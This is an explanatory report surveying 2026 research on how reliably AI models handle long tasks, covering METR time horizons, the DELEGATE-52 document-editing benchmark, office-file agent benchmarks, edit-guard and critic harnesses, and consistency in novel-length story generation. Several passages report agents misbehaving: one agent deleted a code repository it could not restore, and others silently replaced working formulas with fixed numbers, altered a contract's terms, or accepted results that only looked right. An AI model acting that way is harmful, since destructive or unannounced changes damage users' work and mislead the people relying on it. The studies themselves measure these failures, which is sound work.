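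A larger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's trend to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is estimated from a general index of AI ability, and some of the jobs that staff give to AI may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But these two problems seem unlikely to account for a factor of a hundred.

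METR's own findings are similar, though less dramatic. Its agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. So a time horizon of a working week applies to self-contained, checkable work, and we shouldn't expect it to carry over to a week spent on a strategy paper.

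### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord's half-life model applies the pⁿ formula to METR's data, treating each minute of human working time as a step. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 137 minutes, so under this model its risk of failure was about 0.5% per minute, and its chance of completing a task of t minutes was 2^(−t/137). By that formula, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 44 minutes, but METR's figure for the same success rate was 25 minutes.

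The half-life model does better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's time horizons for Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. From the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. But in February 2026 Ord dropped the model's assumption of constant risk, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents' risk of failure probably falls as they work.

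The evidence was a new fit to METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one parameter, k, so that GPT-5's success rate becomes 2^(−(t/137)^k). The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls with time if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for humans. The table compares three curves for GPT-5: constant risk, a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, and a curve of METR's type drawn through its two reported horizons.

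| Task length in human time | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 91% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h 34 min | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 9 h 8 min | 6% | 20% | 24% |

None of these curves drops suddenly. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded on about 36% of tasks that were twice as long as those it completed half the time. The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, predicts a steeper fall, to 25%. But GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than that model predicts.

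That matters most to people who need near-perfect results. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes with constant risk, but about seven seconds with the Weibull curve in the table. Ord notes that the Weibull and METR-type fits differ by a factor of twenty on 99% horizons, and that which is right can't be determined from the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

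### Why an average over many tasks can mislead

Zhao argues that curves like these can't show that the risk of failure falls during a task. For example, a model might have a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and thirty minutes on the other half, with constant risk within each task. Overall, it would succeed on 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, each doubling of length would square the success rate, taking it from 59% to 35% and then to 12%. The average falls more slowly because the model tends to fail early on the tasks it is bad at, so most of its successes on longer tasks come from the kind it is good at.

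METR's results for GPT-5 look a lot like this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that a curve as shallow as GPT-5's could come from tasks in which the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises over time.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate these possibilities. If a model that succeeds at a task once nearly always succeeds again, most of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao describes an independent analysis of METR's repeated runs. After allowing for differences between tasks, it found that the risk of failure seemed to rise as the agent worked. This is the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion, but it assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

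In Zhao's experiments, that assumption failed. Zhao tested two open reasoning models from different families on problems whose individual steps a computer could check. Each model got the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other, and Zhao compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those shared first steps when more steps followed. The longer request was harder from the beginning, before earlier errors or a long stretch of work could have affected the models.

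It's unclear whether agents become more or less reliable as a real task goes on. Differences between tasks may matter more to users. If a model fails every time on a particular two-hour job, running it again won't help, and its success on another two-hour job is little evidence that it can do this one.

### Long inputs

A task can also involve a lot of reading but little work. METR wouldn't count searching ten million words for a few facts as a long task, because the text could be split among separate calls to the model. But a user who pastes in a long document usually expects the model to handle all of it in one call.

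In the running-total experiment, accuracy fell as the task got longer even when the history contained no mistakes, though this decline was almost absent in the largest models at 100 turns. A hundred turns of single words and sums is a short text by current standards, so the largest models' result is weak evidence of how they would handle a 300-page contract.

In Zhao's experiments, longer problems came with longer lists for the model to look things up in, and these lists seemed to cause the largest part of the drop in accuracy. The extra entries added only 144 tokens to the first model's prompt, far too few to strain its context window, so the amount of text may not be the main difficulty. They probably made it harder to pick out the right entry. Zhao also cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that models did each of several independent sub-tasks less accurately when one request combined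 them. In another study Zhao cites, the number of items to process mattered more than the length of the context. If these findings hold generally, a model will answer ten questions about a long document better one at a time than all at once.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Conversations add another problem, because people often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, or "shards". A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn until the model had all the information.

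To find out how many pieces an instruction could be split into before performance fell, the researchers made seven versions of each of 31 instructions, with two to eight pieces. Both models they tested did worse as soon as the instruction came in two pieces. Their best performance fell only slightly, but their results became much less consistent from one attempt to the next. This drop is more sudden than any in METR's data, since one extra turn was enough to cause it, but it came from missing information at the first turn rather than the amount of work.

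The running-total experiment suggests an explanation. A model that answers the first message has to guess whatever the user hasn't said yet, and that guess stays in the conversation, where it can affect every later answer. Larger models were no better at ignoring their own wrong sums, so a larger model may not help with wrong guesses either.

The researchers accept that their simulated user can seem unrealistic and adversarial, because real people rarely ration information so strictly. The test with two pieces answers much of that objection, since everyone sometimes leaves out an important detail and adds it in the next message. When a conversation has gone wrong in this way, it is probably worth starting a new one with the whole request in the first message.

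## Twenty edits to the same document

Starting a new conversation for every request keeps a model's old mistakes out of the chat, but any already in the document remain. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up over repeated edits. In its test, DELEGATE-52, a model edits documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction, twenty times each. The best of the 19 models tested lost or garbled about a fifth of the content.

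### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model must first split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a second call, with no record of the first, it must merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original, so any missing entry or altered amount is the model's error.

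Laban and colleagues call such a pair of edits a round trip. Each run consists of ten round trips, or twenty edits, and each round trip after the first starts from the output of the one before. The ledger has ten different pairs of edits, including one that converts the amounts to euros and back. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs, so their runs repeat some edits.

The original document serves as the reference answer, so nobody had to write out the correct result for each of the test's 2,125 editing tasks. But every edit must be reversible, which rules out requests such as making a recipe more appealing. When an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of sections, the model must record that information in a separate file as part of the task.

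A plain text comparison would penalise harmless changes, so the researchers wrote a scoring program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't affect the score, but writing 800 g lowers it. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the same results. On pairs of documents of similar length, where no large chunk was obviously missing, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

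A model that ignored every instruction would get a perfect score. To rule this out, the team used GPT-5.4 to check whether 12,409 edits were genuine attempts, which is easier to judge than whether they were correct. Models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of cases. About one edit in six was only partial, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. A high score also means only that the content survived both edits, so the split files produced in between could still have been a mess.

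### The scores

The documents are only a few pages long, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model received each one along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it didn't need, such as Hack Club's policy on reimbursing expenses. The table gives average scores for six of the models and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lost ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a ten-point loss |
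|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

Across all 19 models, the average score after twenty edits was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but sixteen points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed the difference.

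The researchers counted a model as ready for a field if it still scored 98% after twenty edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models met it, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code without loss. Models generally did better on code and other structured formats than on prose. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, since developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right.

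However, prose alone makes only a modest difference. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents closer to ordinary prose scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Average scores also fell from 94.0% for edits that needed one operation, such as sorting or classifying, to 82.6% for edits that combined five.

Scores were also lower on longer documents. The team tested GPT-5.4 on versions of the same five documents ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, without the unneeded files. After twenty edits it scored 91.4% on the shortest versions and 59.9% on the longest, with a fairly gradual decline in between. Each extra thousand tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Ten times as many edits therefore made the loss only about five times as large, which is less than if each round trip had added the same amount, although Laban and colleagues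 describe the loss as snowballing.

Removing the unneeded files made almost no difference after the first round trip, but it raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Someone who pastes in a whole folder may therefore see no harm until much later. In an experiment with 100 edits, GPT-5.4 lost 27 points over the first twenty and another 14 over the next eighty, ending at 58.7%. The decline slowed but didn't stop, even though the model was by then repeating edits it had already made.

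Image generators did far worse. None of the nine that the team tested scored above about 30% after twenty edits. The comparison is unfair, though, because some of the image edits discard information. A model that repaints a photograph in the style of Van Gogh can't recover the original details from the painting.

### Sudden losses behind a smooth average

The average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents mostly fall in large drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that loses at least ten points. Critical failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total losses and a larger share for nearly every other model. In the remaining round trips, the document often came back almost intact.

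About 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no critical failure. Critical failures lowered the average score across all runs by 26 points, so the runs that had them must have lost about 48 points to them on average. Smaller losses together averaged about six points per run. The average score of 71.5% therefore describes most of the documents poorly, because nearly half came through twenty edits in fairly good condition and the others lost around half of their score.

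For the owner of one of those other documents, the failure is sudden. A ledger can survive a dozen edits and be ruined by the next two. But the failure doesn't come at any particular number of edits. GPT-5.4 had a 14% chance of a critical failure on the first round trip. Among documents that had no critical failure in the first six round trips, the chance was only about 4% on each of the last four. A user who stops after ten edits to avoid a critical failure will already have run most of the risk.

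A damaged ledger may look fine, unlike an illegal move in Tower of Hanoi, which a simulator caught at once. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the document shrinks. Deletions made up about 70% of GPT-4o's losses but only about a quarter of the Claude models' losses. The rest of the Claude models' losses came from replacing correct entries with wrong ones. Such errors are arguably less excusable than contradictions in a long generated story, because the correct version was in the prompt.

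### Why GPT-5.4 lost less than its first round trip predicts

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in its first round trip. If it had kept the same share in each of the ten round trips, its final score would have been 0.943¹⁰, or 56%, but it was 71.5%. In the running-total experiment, models did worse than this kind of prediction, partly because they could see their earlier wrong answers. Here each edit began in a fresh session, which removes that cause of decline but doesn't explain why the models did better than predicted.

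Repetition explains part of it. Laban and colleagues ran a version of the test in which the model repeated one edit and its inverse ten times. GPT-5.4's score fell from 100% to 94.0% in the first round trip and then only to 87.1% over the next nine. With varied edits on the same documents, it ended at 66.9%. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first time. The researchers suspect that the main test would have shown larger losses if it had used ten different edits for every document.

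But GPT-5.4 was ahead of the prediction even before any edit was repeated, scoring 82.0% after four round trips against a predicted 79.1%. Differences between documents could account for this, as they did for the shallow curves in METR's data. If half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in every round trip, the average loss in the first round trip is 5.7%, the same as GPT-5.4's. But the average score after ten is 65%, because half of the documents are still intact. With some repeated edits as well, a score of 71.5% is not surprising.

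So the average document decays more slowly than the first round trip suggests. That first result is also a poor guide to any particular document, which may hold up as well as Python code or lose half its content.

### Tools that made things worse, and sixteen months of progress

In the main test, models had to write out every file in full, so they could miscopy parts that the edit shouldn't touch. Laban and colleagues therefore also tested four OpenAI models in a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. All four did worse with the harness, even though it listed unneeded files only by name and the models mostly left them unopened. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

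The tools at least doubled the amount of text the models had to read, which tends to hurt accuracy. The models also often retyped files instead of editing them with code. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 used code for 10% and 15% of their edits, and lost eight or nine points in the harness. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 used it for around 40% and lost about three. Four models are weak evidence, but the results suggest that tools help only if the model uses them to avoid retyping the document.

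Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test rather than a measure of overall ability. It adds that production systems can reduce the losses with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. The point about the harness is fair, since few people would restructure a ledger twenty times without checking the results, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much a production system would help.

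Newer models scored much higher. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. The loss in the first round trip fell from 54% to 6%. Progress wasn't steady, though. The reasoning model o1 had already reached 48.1% in December 2024, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 49.5% in April 2025. GPT-5 was no better in August, so a user who had tested only the models from o1 to GPT-5 would have had good reason to think that progress had stopped. Scores then rose to 60.5% with GPT-5.1 in November and 66.1% with GPT-5.2 in December.

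### Agents on office files

DELEGATE-52 uses plain text, but much office work happens in Excel, Word and PowerPoint files, where a cell may hold a formula and a chart may depend on a table elsewhere. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks on such files and on PDFs, and a program checked each finished file. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with written guidance on each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Without the guidance, it passed 64.8%. When GPT-5.5 had a fixed set of document commands instead of Codex, it passed only 13.8%.

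The harness therefore made a fivefold difference, in the direction Microsoft's researchers would expect. Codex let the model write its own programs and inspect the results, while the fixed commands limited it to operations their designers had foreseen. Even so, success dropped quickly on tasks that involved a whole document or several documents, and was close to zero on the most complex Excel workflows. Jiang and colleagues found that agents sometimes completed each local edit but lost track of the whole document, accepted results that only looked right, or replaced working formulas and tables with plain text.

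Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested newer products in September 2026, including a version of Codex labelled gpt-6-sol. Their 170 tasks, called OfficeEditBench, require an agent to make every necessary change and leave everything else alone. In one task, the agent must correct California's electricity total in a workbook and update the presentation's chart and conclusions to match, without changing the raw records. The easy tasks involve one file, while each hard task involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, plus evidence about which changes someone has approved.

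| Codex on OfficeEditBench | Tasks | Passed every check | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 84% | 98 |
| Medium | 70 | 63% | 89 |
| Hard | 50 | 0% | 51 |

The other two products, WorkBuddy and Doubao, also passed none of the hard tasks, although all three delivered usable sets of files in at least 92% of cases. Full passes drop sharply as the tasks get harder, but partial scores fall less abruptly. Wu and Wu caution that the levels have different scoring rules, so even the partial scores aren't strictly comparable.

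Some of the checks may be too strict and reject acceptable wording, but no human reviewed the outputs to find out. All 49 of the file sets that Codex delivered on the hard tasks, and 45 of Doubao's 50, failed a check that unrelated text in the Word document had stayed the same. All eight of Codex's failures on the easy tasks came from making a hidden worksheet visible, which many users would forgive. Other failures are more serious. In the medium tasks, WorkBuddy's operator reported that it had replaced an average formula with a fixed number, which was correct that day but would not update. WorkBuddy also changed a contract's payment deadline and dropped the condition that an invoice must comply with the rules.

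An agent that fails more than a third of such tasks is not necessarily below human standard. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) reset the formatting of one object in a real Word document and asked agents to restore it. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the best of six agents, fully succeeded 62.9% of the time when the instruction listed every change, and 40.7% when the agent had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. Human annotators fully succeeded 50.0% and 34.0% of the time. However, they were more accurate than the agent on individual settings, at 85% against 82% with full instructions and 70% against 59% without, so which did better depends on whether partial success counts.

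Current models still fail most of the time on harder spreadsheet work. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists results on MBABench 2.0, which tests agents on building financial models rather than editing existing files. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code passed 7.9%.

### Preventing and catching the damage

One remedy is to stop the model from rewriting text it has no reason to change. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares ways of editing YAML files, which hold the settings of computer systems. Models that rewrote the whole file scored between 0.024 and 0.976, depending on their capability. When models wrote a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, almost every attempt failed under strict rules. In a third method, ordinary software received the name of a setting and its new value, and changed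 only that value in the file. This method made no errors in any run. Its score doesn't cover mistakes in choosing the setting or the value, but it shows that miscopying is avoidable in this kind of file, even with a weak model.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that instead checks each edit before saving it. An LLM turns the user's instruction into a contract that lists which files the edit may change, how many lines it may change, and which passages it must keep. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name. Ordinary software then enforces the contract, and the editing model can't loosen it once editing has begun.

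The researchers planted faults, such as an unwanted deletion just before saving, in edits to documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. With contracts, none of the faults got through. Without them, two versions of plain patching let through 132 and 120 faults, each in 180 runs, and Git, the standard tool for merging changes to code, let through 123. Models that rewrote the whole file let no faults through but completed fewer than 5% of the tasks safely. With contracts, 84% to 89% of the edits succeeded, compared with 26% to 32% with plain patching.

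These were small, local edits and faults that the researchers designed themselves, and the RevGuard team claims no protection against factual errors. Such a contract also wouldn't help much with the Hack Club ledger, because splitting the ledger by category moves every line, leaving no small set of permitted changes to enforce.

For such edits, a second model could review the result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models. Telling the agent in its system prompt to verify its work raised success by three or four percentage points on average. But one agent given this instruction deleted a code repository to prepare for an extra test, couldn't restore it properly and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction. A separate critic, which started fresh and could run its own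 tests but not change the work, did better. It added 5.9 to 9.5 points on one set of coding tasks and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, and raised costs by at most a quarter.

Code is easier to review than a ledger or a report because the critic can run it. Laban and colleagues' trial of GPT-5.4 as a judge suggests that a model reading two versions of a document will often misjudge how much has changed. A critic that could write its own checks might do better, and the largest losses should be the easiest to catch. For the ledger, a short program could count the entries and add up the amounts before and after each split or merge. It would catch a missing page of transactions before the next edit, though it would miss an expense filed under the wrong category.

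## Writing a story as long as a novel

Unlike an edited ledger, a new novel can't be checked against an original. But its length is easy to measure, and models often stop far short of the length the user requested.

### Stories that stop short

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts of 100 short sections, about 20,000 words, and repeated each request several times. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,198 words on average, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. Some models stopped after a few sections and ended with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Others skipped from an early section to the last one. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections.

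Earlier researchers had noticed that LLMs rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words at once. They blamed a shortage of long answers among the examples that teach models to follow instructions. In 2024, the LongWriter project tried to fix this by training a small model on long texts written by other LLMs. In the 100-section test, that model wrote 6,320 words, far more than the other models, but the length varied greatly between attempts and much of the text was repetition. An LLM judge gave it the lowest quality score of all the models.

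He and colleagues then got much longer texts from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary small model, without training it further. Their software blocked the token that ends a text until the model had reached the last section. Once a section was long enough, the software also made the model much more likely to write the next section's title. The average length rose from 445 words to 15,651, and the judge's quality score stayed the same. So the model could already write longer texts but was very likely to stop early. However, 200-word sections, each with its own theme, need much less continuity than a novel.

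These models are old, and some newer ones are much better at reaching a target length. In a later test that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, GPT-5 averaged 9,050 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, but Grok 4 averaged only 2,765. For models that reach the target, the harder problem is keeping the story consistent.

### Contradictions within 10,000 words

That later test is ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*. It has 2,000 prompts, some with only a premise and others with an opening, an outline, or a fixed beginning and ending. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looks for contradictions and has to quote the passages involved. It sorts the contradictions into 19 types in five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph, but in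 the seventeenth he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 |

Models contradicted themselves most often on factual details and the timeline. Most models also did worse when they had only a premise to start from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words on those prompts, compared with 0.39 when it continued an existing opening.

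The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story, with no sudden jump. If the same rates held for 100,000 words, a novel by GPT-5 would contain about one contradiction and a novel by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five. Most readers would forgive a few slips in a book of that length. But the rates are probably too low, because the judge found only 55% of the errors the researchers planted in a separate set of stories.

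For most types of error, the model on average established a fact about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story and contradicted it between 34% and 49% of the way through. Li and colleagues say the contradictions cluster between 40% and 60%, slightly later than most of their averages. If the two conflicting statements fell at random places in the story, the later one would come about two-thirds of the way through on average. The reported contradictions come earlier than that, which is odd if models lose track as a story goes on. Perhaps the judge checks the first half more thoroughly.

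When a story contradicted itself about geography or dates, the two conflicting passages were about 30% of the story's length apart, the widest gap for any type of error. For confusions of perspective, such as a switch from "she" to "I", the gap was only about 5%. A better memory might therefore reduce errors of geography and dates, but it probably wouldn't reduce confusions of perspective.

Two small Qwen models were less certain about the next token in passages with errors, where entropy was 12% and 19% higher than in the text as a whole. Software could use higher entropy as a signal to stop and check a passage before the story continues.

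### Writing each chapter from a record

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, September 2026) extended the test to 100,000 words, the length of a full novel, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither model reliably wrote even 10,000 words in a single call. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts and 74% of Luna's came within 20% of the target. The paper's harness, NSTAgent, therefore has the model write one chapter at a time.

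The model first writes an outline of 10 to 40 chapters, depending on the story's length, and the outline then stays fixed. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and a record of the story so far, but none of the earlier prose. The record describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. It also lists past events that may matter later and aren't in the outline, as well as anything readers have been led to expect but haven't yet seen, such as the significance of a planted clue or a confrontation.

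If the record isn't enough, the model can reread an earlier chapter or search for a detail. The software rejects any chapter that misses its target length by more than 20%. Once a chapter passes, the model updates the record by replacing the entries for characters who have changed, adding new events and removing promises fulfilled in that chapter. At the end of one 110,700-word story, the record was about 18,500 words long and contained 17 characters, 153 events and six open promises.

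Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary. In that method, the same model works from the same outline but rewrites a free-form summary after every chapter, and it sees only that summary when it writes the next chapter. Details can change in the rewriting. In one story, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

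The table shows how many contradictions the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported per 10,000 words. The judge compared roughly the last 10,000 words of each story with everything before them. Each figure is an average over about 100 stories, or 50 at the longest length.

| Model and method | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
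| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Consistency didn't collapse with either method. With the rolling summary, the error rate rose by 29% for DeepSeek and 41% for Luna as the stories became ten times as long, and most of the rise came before 20,000 words. With the record, it rose by only 13% and 6%. The record made no difference to Luna at 10,000 words, presumably because a good model can summarize most of what matters in such a short story.

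Wan and Chen tested the parts of the harness by removing them one at a time and having DeepSeek write stories of 20,000 words. With the full harness, DeepSeek made 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the record it made 9.4, even though it looked back at earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31. Without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting, it made 9.8. Removing the tools therefore did at least as much harm as removing the record, though Wan and Chen give the record most of the credit. Luna's results support their view better, because Luna looked back only about a quarter as often at that length and still did better with the record than with the summary.

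A 100,000-word story took 259 calls to DeepSeek and cost $1.32 at off-peak prices, compared with $1.39 for a rolling summary. Without the provider's discount for text sent repeatedly, it would have cost $2.28. DOME, an older method that stores the story as a network of linked facts, took about 3,500 calls and cost $0.76 for only 10,000 words, and its stories contained more contradictions.

### What a better harness can and can't fix

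Both methods use the same model with no extra training, so the comparison tests whether better tools can help without a new technology. They clearly can help with length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually missed a 10,000-word target in one call, but in the harness it wrote 100,000 words with little loss of consistency.

But the harness mainly stops the error rate from rising, and the initial rate is still high. At seven contradictions per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would contain about seventy by this judge's count. That initial rate depends heavily on the model. In the same harness, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B made 15.6 per 10,000 words. Further training inside the harness, with scores from LLM judges as the reward, reduced this to 12.1, though the test covered only 20 stories. A larger model or more training can therefore lower the error rate without a new architecture.

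The record can also preserve a mistake. In one horror story Luna wrote, a character is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The new name went into the record, and the later chapters repeated it. Luna had tools for searching the earlier text and correcting the name, but it rarely used either. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry against the chapters before adding it to the record.

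*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier harness with a similar check. Before the model writes each scene, the harness lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what must not happen. It then compares the draft with this list and with the record, and has the model rewrite only the sentences that cause a conflict. A scene enters the record only after it passes.

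In stories of at least 12,000 words, ConWriter cut the rate of contradictions by about half for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus, and by 59% for GPT-5.4 nano. These percentages are shaky because each model wrote only 20 stories. The total fell from about sixteen contradictions to eight for DeepSeek, and from about two contradictions to one for GPT-5.4 nano. ConWriter also made the stories by Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano about a third longer, which could exaggerate the improvement if the judge misses more errors in longer texts.

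### How far to trust the judges

LLM judges miss more in longer texts. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories from an early version of their harness. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000. The longer stories had five times as many words but only two and a half times as many reported contradictions, so they looked more consistent per word.

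This is why the main test counts errors only in the final chapters. To test whether the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could catch contradictions across a long story, the researchers planted 120 explicit ones, some with about 100,000 words between the two statements. It reported all of them. A weaker judge they had tried earlier found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. However, planted contradictions are easy to spot, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may still miss subtler ones.

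In the same check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported a contradiction of the relevant type in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none. It tended to report a single planted contradiction under about four different types. The real number of contradictions in one of these novels could therefore be well below seventy, unless the judge missed many subtle ones.

Different tests also give very different error rates for the same model. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a story in one call, it scored 0.66 errors per 10,000 words in the ConWriter study, where o4-mini was the judge. It scored 6.2 in the study by Wan and Chen, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and each type of error counted only once per story. With DOME, it scored 0.74 in the first study and 9.6 in the second, a thirteenfold difference.

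Some of this gap comes from differences in the prompts, the target lengths and the judges' instructions. The instructions alone can have a large effect. In a trial on 20 stories, Wan and Chen nearly tripled the number of reported errors by adding a marker to show the judge that every chapter counted. So the rates are useful for comparing two methods under the same judge, but they aren't reliable counts of the errors in a story. A stricter judge could easily raise the estimate for a GPT-5 novel from one contradiction to ten.

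Human readers may not notice most of these errors. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to search 200 stories for 1,000 planted errors. The novelists found an average of 14% or 17% (the researchers give both figures), while the automatic checker found 55%. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have read very carefully. But most people don't check novels against a list of error types either, and a contradiction that nobody notices does little harm.

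There is much less evidence about whether people would enjoy a whole book written this way. Wan and Chen used no human readers. Their judge gave both methods average scores between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length, and scores that vary so little are weak evidence about quality. He and colleagues ran a small blind trial in which human ratings of fluency and coherence agreed with their automatic scores, but a coherent, consistent story can still be dull or badly written.

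### A model trained on novels

Pageshift, which develops book-writing models, has tried to improve their writing by changing how they are trained. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at the company argue that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at fiction. Assistants learn to answer directly and honestly, while novelists hold back information and write characters who lie.

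They therefore trained Ministral 3 14B Base, a model without the usual assistant training, on about 6,000 public-domain books. Other LLMs first summarised each book scene by scene, then by chapter and then as a whole. The model learned to work in the opposite direction, from a short request to a plan for the book, then to plans for the chapters, and finally to the author's original text. This training method is new, but the architecture is still a transformer.

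Pageshift claims that its model beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The evidence comes only from first chapters, written in response to 360 prompts and scored on seven tests of storytelling. One test is whether a character responds when something blocks their goal. LLMs extract the relevant information from each chapter, and a fixed set of rules determines whether the chapter passes.

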